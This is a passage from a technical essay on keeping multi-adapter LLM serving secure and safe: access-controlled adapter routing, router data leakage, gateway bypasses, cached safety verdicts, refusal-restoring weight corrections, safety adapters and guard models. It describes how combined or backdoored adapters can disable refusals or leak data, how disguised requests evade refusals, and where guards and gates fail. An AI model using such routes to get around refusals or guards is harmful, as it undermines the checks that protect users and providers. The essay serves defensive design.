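2. List the exact adapter revisions this caller may use.
3. Rule out any combination of them that the provider hasn't approved.
4. Let the router choose from what remains.
5. Check the adapters the engine is about to run against the same list.
6. Record the caller, the revisions and their strengths.

Let P be the set of permitted adapters and sᵢ(x) the router's score for adapter i on prompt x. The router picks the adapter in P with the largest sᵢ(x). The receptionist's wording changes the scores but not P, so no prompt can make the router pick the records adapter, which is outside P. A prompt can still affect which adapter in P the router picks.

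A stricter goal is for forbidden adapters to have no influence at all. A provider could test this by deleting them from a copy of the server and sending the same prompts to the original and the copy. If the two servers choose different adapters or strengths, the forbidden adapters are still influencing the choice.

### What filtering afterwards gives away

Suppose the server instead scores all three adapters and checks permission later. The receptionist asks about a patient, and the router gives strengths of 0.6 to records, 0.3 to appointments and 0.1 to billing.

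If the server refuses the request at this point, the receptionist learns that a restricted adapter matched the question. If it sets the records adapter's strength to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the remaining strengths add up to 0.4 instead of 1. The answer is then less specialised than usual, by an amount that depends on the restricted adapter's original strength.

Rescaling the other two to 0.75 and 0.25 fixes this case. A softmax divides every adapter's term by the same total, which cancels out in the rescaling, so these are the strengths the router would have given without the records adapter. But this works only if each adapter's score is independent of the others and the server keeps all the scores. If the router keeps only its first choice and the check removes it, no adapter is left, even though the appointments adapter might have answered well.

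Some companies filter the finished answer instead. Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues argue in *Secure LLM inference* that such filters miss some confidential material and block some harmless answers. The model has also already used the restricted knowledge by the time the filter runs.

### Splitting the data by permission

Restricting who can use an adapter protects data only if the data is in that adapter and nowhere else. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides an organisation's documents by who may read them and trains a separate LoRA adapter on each part. For each question, the system ranks the adapters by relevance, excludes those the user may not access, and applies the most relevant one left.

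The test used pages from 21 websites and treated each site as a separate permission category. Given the first half of each page, the model predicted the second half. Its predictions were scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Base model | Best match, all adapters allowed | Best match, right adapter forbidden | Average of the two best matches, all allowed |
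|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

A perplexity of 1.9 means that Mistral gave the correct next token a typical probability of 1/1.9, or 53%. Without access, the probability fell to 1/28.2, or 3.5%. The adapters had evidently memorised much of the text, so it matters who can use them.

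In the last column, averaging the two best matches raised perplexity more than forbidding the right adapter did on three of the four models. An unsuitable adapter can therefore raise perplexity by itself, and this probably explains some of the increase in the "forbidden" column, rather than missing knowledge. In a separate experiment that gives a fairer comparison, Fleshman and colleagues removed documents and retrained the affected adapter without them. Perplexity on those documents rose from 1.4–2.9 to 11.9–25.8, which is still a large loss of recall.

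Neither experiment included an attacker trying to extract the text. The protection comes from the design, because weights that never enter the calculation can't affect the answer. A provider still needs to check that its own system follows the design. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for this, called access advantage.

### Can the router leak the data?

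AdapterSwap trains its adapters on separate sets of documents, but it builds its router using sample documents from every permission category. It turns these samples into vectors and uses the category labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. Removing one category would change those directions, so the system would fail the deletion test above.

A year later, two of the same researchers, Fleshman and Van Durme, argued against such routers. They said organisations with strict security can't train a router on labelled data from several protected compartments, because someone with access to the router might extract information about that data. They cite membership inference attacks, which work because trained models tend to be more confident about examples they have seen. If a caller could see the router's scores, an unusually confident score for a memo might suggest that the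 memo was in the training data. They didn't try this on a router, so how much one would leak in practice is unknown.

In the AdapterSwap tests, routing was less accurate without the labels. The router ranked the right adapter first for 69% to 81% of documents, compared with 45% to 53% for a method that ignores the labels. That method still used documents from every category, so it wouldn't fully answer the objection either.

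SEQR avoids the problem because it needs no router training. The matrix its adapters share is random, so it contains no information about anyone's documents. Each adapter's mean and standard deviation depend on private data, but they reveal far less than a trained router could, and each compartment can calculate them separately.

A provider that prefers a learned gate could train one for each tenant. With a single large gate, the provider could block the outputs that select forbidden adapters, but the rest of the gate's weights would still have learned from everyone's data. If each tenant's gate had 262,000 weights, as in Shah and Wagle's four-adapter example, gates for 100 tenants would take about 26 million weights, fewer than one typical public adapter for an 8-billion-weight model. Tenants with confidential departments would have the same problem internally and might need a gate for each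 role.

### AC-LoRA and the problem with hints

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for company chatbots that needs no router training. The system stores each adapter with embeddings of the documents it was trained on. It compares a user's question only with documents that user is allowed to see, then retrieves the matching adapters. If several match, it merges their outputs, giving more weight to closer matches.

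Adapters need only one file per department, instead of a separate model for every group of employees with the same rights. With n permission zones there are 2ⁿ possible groups, according to Huawei's *AC-LoRA* repository, so ten departments would give 1,024 groups and twenty would give more than a million.

In tests on two datasets, Lazier and colleagues found that AC-LoRA matched or exceeded the best existing methods for mixing adapters in answer quality. Isolation again requires that the base model learned only from public data and that the adapters' training sets don't overlap. The provider also has to protect the stored embeddings as carefully as the adapters, because both come from confidential documents.

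AC-LoRA deliberately relaxes the isolation in one case. If the most relevant adapter is off limits to a user, the system hints that the best information may be inaccessible. This is useful inside a company because an employee then knows to ask for access. But to produce the hint, the system must compare the question with forbidden material.

Suppose the bank has a restricted adapter about branch closures. An employee asks about closing the Leeds branch and gets a hint, then asks about York and gets none. The employee may reasonably conclude that Leeds is on the list. Nobody has published a test of how much such questioning would reveal, and similar town names might make the hints less reliable. But a provider has no good reason to offer these hints between competing tenants.

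### Alice and Charlie

IBM's researchers have built permission filtering into a serving system. Their project, secure-inference, works with llm-d, an open-source framework for running language models on clusters of machines. According to llm-d's *secure-inference* page, a gateway in front of the model servers verifies a signed token, looks up the user and the requested model, and uses a policy engine to decide whether to allow the request.

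The tutorial *Enable secure LLM inferencing over protected enterprise content with access-controlled LoRA adapters* has two users and three adapters, each trained on a technical manual. Alice, a systems engineer, may use the adapters for IBM's z17 mainframe and its Power servers. Charlie, a storage expert, may use only the adapter for FlashSystem storage. Both may use the base model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

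When Alice asks about the z17 and requests automatic selection, the system compares her question with the descriptions of the adapters she may use and picks the z17 adapter. When Charlie asks about the z17, that adapter isn't a candidate because he isn't allowed to use it, so the base model answers. Restricting the candidates protects the adapter where a check on the requested name would not, because Charlie's request names only the base model, which he is allowed to use.

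The response always carries the base model's name, so Charlie can't tell from it which adapter ran. Administrators can check the router's log, which records both the model the user requested and the one that answered. They can also read a vLLM status page that lists the loaded adapters and the time of each one's latest request. A provider should keep tenants away from that page, because it shows them adapter activity that they could otherwise only try to infer from loading times.

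The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it. vLLM accepts adapter names itself, so anyone who can reach vLLM directly can avoid the check, although Venkatesh and colleagues write that unauthorised users can't reach restricted adapters "under any circumstances". The tutorial runs a tiny model on an ordinary processor and shows that the steps work in order, but it doesn't test whether users can bypass them. The project's code is in llm-d's incubation area and has no published release, although IBM calls the project production-ready.

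### Checks that miss a path

A sound gateway can still leave some routes unchecked. In December 2025, developers of the application framework Llama Stack fixed two such gaps, recorded in the project's *Composable building blocks to build Llama Apps*. The router checked permissions on its normal path but not on its fallback path, and the list of available models included some that the user had no right to see. The final check in step 5 would catch the first kind of mistake because it examines what is about to run, regardless of how the request got there. Preventing the second kind requires applying the same permission filter to every model listing.

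A request's target can also change after the permission check. The *adapter rollout* guide from llm-d describes a rule that lets administrators redirect requests to a different model or adapter, for example to introduce a new version gradually. If the gateway approves a request for "clinic-records" and a later rule sends it to a new revision, the caller may get weights that nobody has approved. Permission should therefore apply to the revision that runs.

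Some platforms set permissions for a whole service. Red Hat's *Enabling authentication and authorization for an LLM inference service* describes OpenShift AI applying authentication and authorisation to the inference service, and KServe's *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* shows one such service listing several adapters. Unless the provider adds a finer check, a caller with access to the service could presumably request any of its adapters.

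The simplest solution is to give each tenant a separate service with only that tenant's adapters. AMD's guide to its AIM Engine describes a similar setup, in which each service can access only its own adapters, in a read-only folder, and the list is fixed by default when the service is created. The server can't select an adapter whose file it can't access. But if each service also needs its own copy of the base model, the tenants no longer share the largest part of the cost.

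A provider can also fail to identify which customer is making a request. The bank's application may have permission to use every adapter the bank owns, while the customer typing into it should reach only one. If the provider sees only the application's credential, it will give the customer's request the application's broad rights. To prevent this, the application has to pass on the customer's identity or request a narrower permission for that conversation.

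### Permission inside the model

A provider can also make adapter access depend on a secret token in the prompt. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026), a trained gate selects an adapter that can reveal personal data if the prompt starts with a valid token, and one trained to hide that data if the token is missing or wrong.

The gate chose the correct adapter every time in tests on five small models, using e-mails, court cases and reviews. It reads only the first position in the prompt, so instructions later in the text can't change the route. Someone who steals a key can use it until the organisation replaces it and retrains the gate.

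Those are good results, but an ordinary lookup at the gateway would make the same decision without any training, and could revoke a stolen credential by deleting one entry. The more valuable idea is that, by default, a caller without a key gets the adapter designed to protect privacy.

Letting the model alone decide who may use an adapter is riskier than checking permission outside it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues) tested whether language models follow access rules when they write database queries. It compared giving the model instructions, training it with LoRA to recognise permissions, and checking each query against the policy in a separate step. The separate check made refusals more precise. Permission to use an adapter is even easier to check outside the model, because the server only has to compare an identifier with a list.

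### Lists of allowed combinations

Adapters that are safe on their own can be harmful when combined, so a provider whose system mixes adapters needs a list of combinations it has tested, in addition to permissions for each adapter. Keeping tenants apart makes that list much shorter.

Take 100 tenants with 5 adapters each. If any two of the 500 adapters could run together, there would be

500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs

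If both adapters must belong to the same tenant, there are

100 × (5 × 4 / 2) = 1,000 pairs

At one minute per test, the first list takes 87 days on one GPU and the second takes 17 hours. For triples, there are 20,708,500 combinations without the restriction and again 1,000 with it. The provider could even test every set of two or more adapters within each tenant. There are 26 such sets per tenant and 2,600 altogether, so testing them all takes less than two days if the strengths are fixed.

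Updates also become manageable. When a tenant replaces one of its five adapters, the provider has to retest 4 pairs instead of 499.

Public adapters lengthen the list again. If all 100 tenants may also use the same 10 public adapters, the possible pairs are

- 1,000 within the tenants' own collections
- 100 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 that join a private adapter to a public one
- 45 between two public adapters

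The total of 6,045 is six times as many, but testing them all would still take only about four days on one GPU. The 45 public pairs deserve the most attention, because a stranger could have built two of those adapters to work together and every tenant could load them. A supplier could get around a ban on same-supplier pairs by opening a second account.

The list has to name each complete set of adapters that may run together, because a set can be unsafe even if every pair in it is safe. Suppose a model's refusal margin is 1.0 and each of three adapters lowers it by 0.4. Any two adapters leave a margin of 0.2, so the model still refuses a harmful request and all three pairs pass. All three together lower the margin to −0.2, so the model complies, but a server that checked only pairs would allow this set.

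The router also has to choose among approved sets of adapters instead of picking adapters one by one. Suppose three adapters score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the provider has approved every pair except the top two. The router can add up the scores in each approved pair and choose the pair with the higher total, 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 over 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. If it chooses separately for each token or layer, the approved set has to cover every adapter used anywhere in the request. If a later turn in the conversation reuses the KV cache, the set also has to cover the adapters that helped produce the cache, because they still influence the answer through it.

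It is unclear how much quality users would lose under such a list. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model traffic that identifies the adapter behind each request, so a provider would have to use its own logs to learn which combinations its tenants need.

### Knowledge that doesn't divide neatly

Dividing data by permission works best when each document belongs to one group. But a salary table might be in both a personnel file and an engineer's e-mail. If the engineering adapter is trained on the e-mail, blocking the personnel adapter doesn't protect the salaries. The provider would have to find duplicates and paraphrases before training, and exact matching won't find the paraphrases.

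People with broad permissions can be hard to serve well. An executive may be allowed to use all twenty departmental adapters, but Fleshman and colleagues got poor results when they averaged every permitted adapter. A system that picks only one adapter will do poorly on a question about both sales and engineering. AC-LoRA's weighted merging is meant to help with this. A company could also train an extra adapter on two departments' combined data for people cleared to see both, but it would then have another adapter to test and protect.

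Other methods try to avoid strict division. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, train two models on documents with different access levels and combine their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower value. If one model has read a confidential name and gives it a probability of 0.9, while the other gives it 0.001, an ordinary average is about 0.45. The harmonic mean is

2 × 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 + 0.001) ≈ 0.002

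so the combined model is very unlikely to produce the name. Segal and colleagues report usefulness comparable to that of unprotected models. By itself, though, the average hides the name from people who are entitled to see it as well, and a secret that both models have read gets no protection.

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single model and steers its internal state towards what the current user may know. This allows finer distinctions than separate adapters and needs no extra training. But the restricted knowledge remains in the weights used for every user, so protection depends on the steering working for every prompt. With separate adapters, the server leaves out the weights of any adapter the user may not access.

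### When nothing is permitted

If none of a caller's permitted adapters suits the question, IBM's system uses the base model, which keeps the service running and doesn't reveal whether a restricted adapter exists. However, the answer may be poor. Charlie could get a fluent but wrong explanation of the z17 from a model that wasn't trained on the manual. The application could label every base-model answer as general knowledge, whether or not a restricted adapter matched, so that the label doesn't reveal whether one exists.

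The base model is also a bad fallback if an adapter carries some of the safety training, like the clinic's adapter that refuses questions about lethal doses. The provider should apply any necessary safety adapter to every request, outside the router's control, and include that adapter in every combination it tests. If it can't, it is safer to refuse every question that has no suitable permitted adapter, using the same message each time.

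Restricting who can run an adapter also doesn't change how it behaves. Kaplan's backdoored assistant leaks in conversations about the confidential drug data, so limiting it to staff cleared to discuss that data would keep everyone else away from it but wouldn't prevent the leak.

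## How can the combined model be kept safe?

Even after the permission filter removes forbidden adapters, the router can assemble a model that nobody has run. A provider can test that model before its first use, correct its weights, add an adapter that makes it refuse more often, or have a separate model check its inputs and outputs.

### Testing once and storing the verdict

A safety test takes minutes and a user expects an answer within seconds, so the server can't run the test while the user waits. The provider can instead test each combination once and store the verdict for the server to look up. The lookup key needs at least

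- the exact version of the base model
- the hash of each adapter revision, including its settings
- the strength of each adapter
- the numerical precision

Even small differences in model version matter. The two Mistral adapters that Aharon and colleagues rejected declared versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the model, while the server ran 0.3. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also treats limited numerical precision as a source of unstable results, even when a model always picks its most likely next token.

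The adapters' strengths can matter more than either. In the earlier example from *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, Llama-2-7B-chat used a safety adapter and a harmful task adapter, with strengths that added up to 1. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that got the worst rating.

| Strength of the safety adapter | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
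|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

A safety verdict from a test at adapter strength 0.4 would be badly wrong at 0.3. But a router can produce almost any strength, and a 16-bit number has more than 15,000 possible values between 0 and 1. A stored verdict doesn't match a request at even a slightly different strength, so exact lookups would nearly always fail.

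Rounding the strengths fixes this if the server also runs the rounded strengths. If it rounded to steps of 0.2 only for the lookup, a mixture with 0.31 of the safety adapter would pass based on the test at 0.4 but run at 0.31, close to the 0.3 at which a third of the answers got the worst rating.

If the mixing weights vary in steps of 0.25 and add up to 1, two adapters have three possible mixtures. Testing the 1,000 pairs from the earlier example of 100 tenants would then take 3,000 tests, or 50 hours on one GPU at a minute each. Steps of 0.05 give 19 mixtures per pair, which would take about 13 days to test. Coarser steps save testing but give the router less freedom to find a good mixture.

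If a router chooses new strengths for every token, rounding them still leaves too many sequences of mixtures to test. With three mixtures and a 200-token answer, there are 3²⁰⁰ possible sequences, a 96-digit number. The whole sequence matters because earlier mixtures still influence later tokens through the KV cache. A provider that wants exact safety verdicts has to fix the strengths for the whole request, including any cached conversation it reuses. Otherwise it can only test a sample of sequences.

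Capping the adapters' total strength shrinks the range that needs testing and may also reduce interference. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much other adapters can disturb one adapter's classification margin. The bound is proportional to 1 plus the sum of the absolute strengths, so halving the strengths of two full-strength adapters lowers it by a third. The proof assumes that the adapters' tasks have little in common, and it covers classification rather than refusal. The bound doesn't protect against suppliers who design their adapters to interact.

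A stored verdict is also only as reliable as the test behind it. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested merged models on harmful requests in plain form and in six publicly known disguises. Gemma-2-9B with an added maths skill answered 2% of the plain requests, the lowest rate among six such models, but it answered 60% in at least one disguise. A provider that tested only plain requests would have stored a pass for Gemma. Phi-4-mini answered 14% in both tests. Merging didn't cause Gemma's weakness, because the unmerged model already answered 64% of the disguised requests.

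Adding six disguises makes each test about seven times as long, so the 3,000 tests take 15 days instead of two. Nobody appears to have published results from a server that stores verdicts this way. The savings can be calculated, but it is unknown how much harm the verdicts would prevent.

### Correcting the weights

If a combination fails, the provider might be able to repair it. Safe LoRA (2024) compares a model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which the training moved each layer. It then measures how similar an adapter's correction is to its projection, the part that lies along those directions. If the similarity is below a threshold, Safe LoRA keeps only the projection. The threshold has to be chosen carefully. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports tuning it between 0.1 and 1.0 for a comparison that included Safe LoRA.

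Discarding everything outside those directions can also discard the skill the adapter was for. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the outside parts instead. For each matrix, their method:

1. finds the main input and output directions that safety training changed
2. splits BA into four parts, according to whether the inputs and the outputs lie along those directions
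3. keeps the part where both do
4. multiplies each other part by 1 / (1 + E/R)
5. compresses the result to the adapter's original rank

E is the part's energy, the sum of its squared entries. R is the energy of the kept part plus 5% of the total energy. If the kept part has an energy of 4 and the other three have 2, 2 and 12, then R is 4 + 1 = 5. Those three are multiplied by 0.71, 0.71 and 0.29, so the part with the most energy shrinks most.

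For the test, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that each model failed to refuse, then its score for following instructions.

| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 2.7%, 73.6% | 2.5%, 76.5% |
| Uncorrected adapter | 60.6%, 83.0% | 48.9%, 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1%, 80.9% | 4.0%, 85.1% |
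| CSULoRA | 1.7%, 79.2% | 1.4%, 85.8% |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models and kept much or all of the improvement in following instructions. Safe LoRA worked on only one of them at its default threshold. A program scored the answers by searching for typical refusal phrases, so the test doesn't measure how harmful the answers without those phrases were. It also covers only two small models, each with one adapter at a time.

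A server that mixes adapters could correct each one before mixing them or correct their sum, and the results can differ greatly. For example, two adapters might each have one part along the safety directions and one part outside them. The first has +3 along and 1 outside, and the second has −3 along and 1 outside.

When each adapter is corrected separately, its energies are 9 and 1, so R is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5. The part outside the safety directions is multiplied by 1 / (1 + 1/9.5) = 0.90. When the server adds the corrected adapters, the parts along the safety directions cancel and the outside parts add up to 1.81.

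If the server adds the adapters first, the sum has 0 along and 2 outside, with energies of 0 and 4. R drops to 0.2, so the multiplier is 1 / (1 + 4/0.2) = 0.048 and the outside part shrinks to 0.10. Correcting the adapters separately leaves 19 times as much of the outside part. This difference follows from the published formula, but the experiments didn't test it.

A plain projection avoids this problem because projecting two adapters and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then projecting the sum. SubSafe-Merge, by Ma, Shi and colleagues, works this way when the server simply adds the updates. It estimates the directions that control refusal by comparing the base model with a public copy that has had its refusals removed, then deletes the part of each update that lies along those directions.

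On Qwen2.5-7B with an uncensored fine-tune at a strength of 0.6, this cut harmful answers from 46% to 18%, about the base model's level, and left maths accuracy at 80%. With a fine-tune that had lost its refusals through further training, the rate fell only from 47% to 45%. That fine-tune's changes lay almost entirely outside the estimated directions.

The two methods also treat different changes as dangerous. CSULoRA keeps changes along the directions of safety training, while SubSafe-Merge deletes changes along the directions of refusal. CSULoRA would leave an adapter untouched if it exactly reversed the main effects of safety training, because those changes would lie along its protected directions. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call these directions a proxy and don't offer a guarantee.

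Nobody appears to have tested whether correcting the sum of several adapters restores refusals. Ma, Shi and colleagues added one fine-tune at a time. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) comes closest, with a small experiment that computes a correction from two adapters together. Before merging, it finds the direction in which the two adapters differ and removes that direction from one of them. The experiment measures accuracy and leaked reasoning, not refusals. Correcting the sum at each matrix would also leave interactions between layers uncorrected, and these can cause harm even when each layer looks acceptable separately.

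None of these corrections requires retraining, but each needs a second version of the base model for comparison, either from before safety training or without refusals. Applying CSULoRA to a sum of adapters means repeating the calculation for every set of strengths, which is practical for a stored list of combinations but not for strengths that change with every token.

### Adding a safety adapter

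A provider can also leave the tenants' adapters unchanged and add its own adapter that encourages refusal. *CLEAR*, from August 2026, does this with the risk-scoring gate described earlier. The table compares *CLEAR* with the same kind of adapter applied at full strength to every request.

| Model and method | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Unsafe prompts refused (XSTest) | Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
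|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no safety adapter | 32.3% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 66.8% |
| Always on | 0% | 82.5% | 6.4% | 64.2% |
| *CLEAR* | 0.5% | 92.5% | 4.8% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, no safety adapter | 9.5% | 48.5% | 4.8% | 56.7% |
| Always on | 1.0% | 88.5% | 4.4% | 54.5% |
| *CLEAR* | 0% | 96.0% | 9.6% | 55.4% |

The gated and always-on versions both nearly eliminate harmful answers on HarmBench. On Llama, the gate preserves maths skills but doesn't help with general knowledge. On Gemma, the gated version refuses more than twice as many safe prompts as the always-on version.

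The gate has only 664,129 weights, but the model has to process each prompt twice, once without the adapter to compute the score and once with it. Cached prompts are also harder to reuse, because attention keys and values computed at a score of 0.3 are wrong at 0.7. The score is another continuous strength that should be part of the verdict's key, so rounding it would help here too.

More fundamentally, the gate is itself a router that reads user input, so a carefully worded prompt might keep the score low. An always-on adapter avoids this problem because its strength doesn't depend on the prompt.

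An always-on safety adapter can still lose its effect if it shares a fixed total strength with other adapters. In the fusion experiment, giving the task adapter another tenth of the total raised the share of worst answers from 2% to 33%. The provider should therefore set the safety adapter's strength outside the router. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) also warns that merging can dilute refusals, and recommends reporting the worst result for any task, not just the average. However, too much strength can make the model refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, as the mixture at 0.4 tended to do.

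A provider could combine the two designs by setting a minimum strength for the safety adapter. If the strength were 0.5 + 0.5g, where g is the gate's score, a harmful prompt that scored 0 would still get the adapter at half strength. The provider would need to test this design separately, because half the strength may give much less than half the protection.

It is also unclear how well either version works alongside a tenant's adapter, since none of *CLEAR*'s published results includes one. A tenant's adapter could weaken the safety adapter's effect or change the internal state that the gate reads. Running the gate with the tenants' adapters switched off would prevent the second problem.

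Another option is to build the safety adapter into each customer's adapter before serving it. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) does this with a method meant to affect the customer adapter's skill as little as possible. In the paper's tests, projecting the customer's adapter onto the safety adapter's directions instead removed most of the customer's adapter and sharply reduced its performance on the task.

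### A guard model that no adapter touches

The safeguards described so far all act on weights that tenants' adapters also affect. A guard model avoids this by running separately with its own weights. It reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The four guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), for example, receive only text, not the internal state of the model they protect. An adapter can therefore affect such a guard's decision only by changing the answer the guard reads.

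A guard is particularly useful against a composition attack like the one in *Colluding LoRA*, because it still works after the adapters have disabled the model's refusals. The attack also succeeds with plainly worded harmful requests, which guards are good at recognising.

They are much worse at other things. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards on six sets of requests. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100.

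| Test set | Llama Guard 3 (8 billion weights) | Llama Guard 4 (12 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| HarmBench | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.1 | 73.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 71.9 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 54.0 | 51.2 |

The newer, larger guard did worse on every set. Both guards did well on HarmBench, so a provider that relies on that benchmark will overestimate how well they work on ToxicChat, which consists of messages from real users.

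Guards can also miss harm that only a specialist would notice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help misleading people. Their guard, trained on finance, medicine and law, beat the earlier WildGuard by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. Part of that lead may come from training on examples produced in much the same way as the test examples. Still, a provider that serves a bank and a clinic has good reason to test its guard on finance and medicine.

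Guard models can also miss misinformation. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma-27B flagged only 6% of English prompts for misinformation, and none in Igbo. A guard that reads only conversations would miss the e-mails that Kaplan's assistant sends, so the provider has to check the model's actions too.

A guard with separate weights may still share some of the main model's blind spots, because both can come from the same model family. *TRACE* (2026) lists guards built from the Llama and Qwen families, which many providers also serve. The provider can reduce this risk by choosing a guard from another family and testing the two models together on the same requests.

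The models in that list have between 0.6 and 20 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they need 1.2 to 40 gigabytes of memory, but one copy can serve every tenant. Checking the answer also adds delay, because the user shouldn't see any text that the guard hasn't approved.

Some companies save memory by making the guard an adapter. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (Balusamy and Mohan, 2026) describes such guards at JPMorgan Chase. A guard like this remains independent only if the server never mixes it with a tenant's adapter and tenants can't replace it.

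### Screening outlying adapters

A server could also look for adapters that behave oddly while it chooses among them. Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki (2025) tested this idea in *LoRAtorio*, using image models that turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Their system compares each adapter's prediction with the base model's in every small patch of the picture and gives more weight to adapters that differ more. They assume that an adapter differs most where it is most relevant.

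An adapter can also differ from the others because it is faulty. The researchers made one adapter that had memorised a single image and another that was labelled with the wrong concept. Without screening, a corrupted adapter got the largest share of the weight in 17% of test prompts, and more than an equal share in 83%.

They then measured how far each adapter's predictions were from the base model's, and how well its pictures matched its label. The five clean adapters had distances between 0.008 and 0.022, compared with 0.050 for the adapter that had memorised an image and 0.082 for the mislabelled one. The mislabelled adapter scored 16.6 for matching its label, while the clean ones scored 25 to 36. One pass through the model was enough to distinguish both bad adapters from the clean ones.

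This result comes from too few adapters to show much about how often the screen would raise false alarms. Distance alone may also work less well for text, since the adapter for the wrong Llama version didn't stand out in Aharon and colleagues' trial run. Checking adapters one at a time is also unlikely to reveal those that collude. Screening is therefore best suited to removing broken or crudely made adapters before the router can favour them.

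### Tracing a bad answer

When a harmful answer gets through, the provider needs to know which model produced it. The adapter names aren't enough to identify the model, so the log should contain everything in the verdict's key, plus the system prompt, the engine's version and the guard's decisions. The record of adapter strengths is tiny if they stay fixed for a request. If a router picks two adapters for each of 64 matrices at each of 500 tokens, the log needs 64,000 entries, or about 256 kilobytes at four bytes each.

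Even a complete log may not be enough to reproduce the answer. Balusamy and Mohan traced one cause to the GPU routine that computes Ax, the first step in applying an adapter. To save time, the routine splits a long sum into parts and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. For example, 10³⁰ − 10³⁰ + 1 gives 1 when added from left to right, but 0 if the computer first adds 1 to −10³⁰ and rounds the 1 away.

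In one experiment, three models each ran the same prompts ten times, always choosing the most likely next token. The text differed from the first run in 17.3% of later maths answers and 15.0% of later programs. In 84 of 2,700 maths comparisons, the answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one case, a difference of about one ten-millionth in a single number changed the final answer from 7 to 8.

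Adapter-based guards also vary from run to run. A toxicity checker gave a slightly different score in 81% of repeated runs, although only 7 of 9,000 decisions changed. All seven changes involved two comments whose original scores were exactly on the threshold.

Adding the parts in a fixed order removed all the variation between runs with the same batch size and made answers only 1.7% slower on average. But 39% of outputs still changed when the batch size went from 1 to 16, 32 or 64. On a shared server, the batch size depends on what other tenants are doing, so the provider should log it as well.

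An investigator shouldn't conclude much from one harmless replay. If a combination gives the harmful answer in 5% of runs, a single replay will probably miss it, but 60 independent replays have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. The replays should cover several batch sizes, because repeating the same set-up with the fixed-order routine may produce the same text 60 times.

### One request from start to finish

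Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks the assistant to move a patient's appointment and explain the cancellation fee by e-mail.

1. The gateway identifies the receptionist and leaves only the appointments and billing adapters in the candidate set.
2. The guard reads the request and finds nothing harmful.
3. The router gives appointments 0.68 and billing 0.32, and the server rounds these to 0.75 and 0.25.
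4. The server looks up the verdict for this exact mixture together with the safety adapter, and finds a pass. Without one, it would use the appointments adapter and the safety adapter, a combination that has already passed, and send the new mixture for testing.
5. The engine runs the approved weights, including any correction the provider made before the test, with the safety adapter at its fixed strength.
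6. The guard checks the draft e-mail and its recipient before the assistant can send it.
7. The server logs the revisions, strengths, precision, batch size and guard decisions.

A week later, the patient complains that the e-mail contained somebody else's billing details. The provider finds the adapter combination in the log and withdraws the combination's verdict, so the server stops using that combination. The provider then searches for other e-mails the combination produced and replays the request to find out whether the adapters caused the leak.

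## What do providers do now, and who is responsible?

The public guides for today's engines and hosting services explain in detail how to load and request an adapter, but say much less about testing. Companies may run safety checks that they don't publish, so this comparison covers only documented practice.

### Engines

vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are programs that an operator installs and runs, so all three can use adapters from anywhere. They differ in how many adapters a request can combine. vLLM allows one per prompt. SGLang takes a list of prompts and a matching list of adapter names, one for each prompt. In llama.cpp, a request can list several adapters with a strength for each, and any adapter missing from the list gets a strength of 0. A caller can therefore mix the adapters on the server without a router.

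LoRAX, another open-source engine, is even more permissive. According to a copy of the LoRAX README, a request can name any adapter on Hugging Face for the server to fetch, and can also merge several adapters. If an operator opened both features to the public, a caller could load two strangers' adapters and combine them in one step, which is the situation Ding's composition attack requires.

NVIDIA's NIM is a packaged server for companies that run models themselves. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning with LoRA* describes a folder that the server can scan at regular intervals. The server loads adapters copied into the folder and unloads those deleted from it, so anyone who can write to the folder can change which adapters the server runs.

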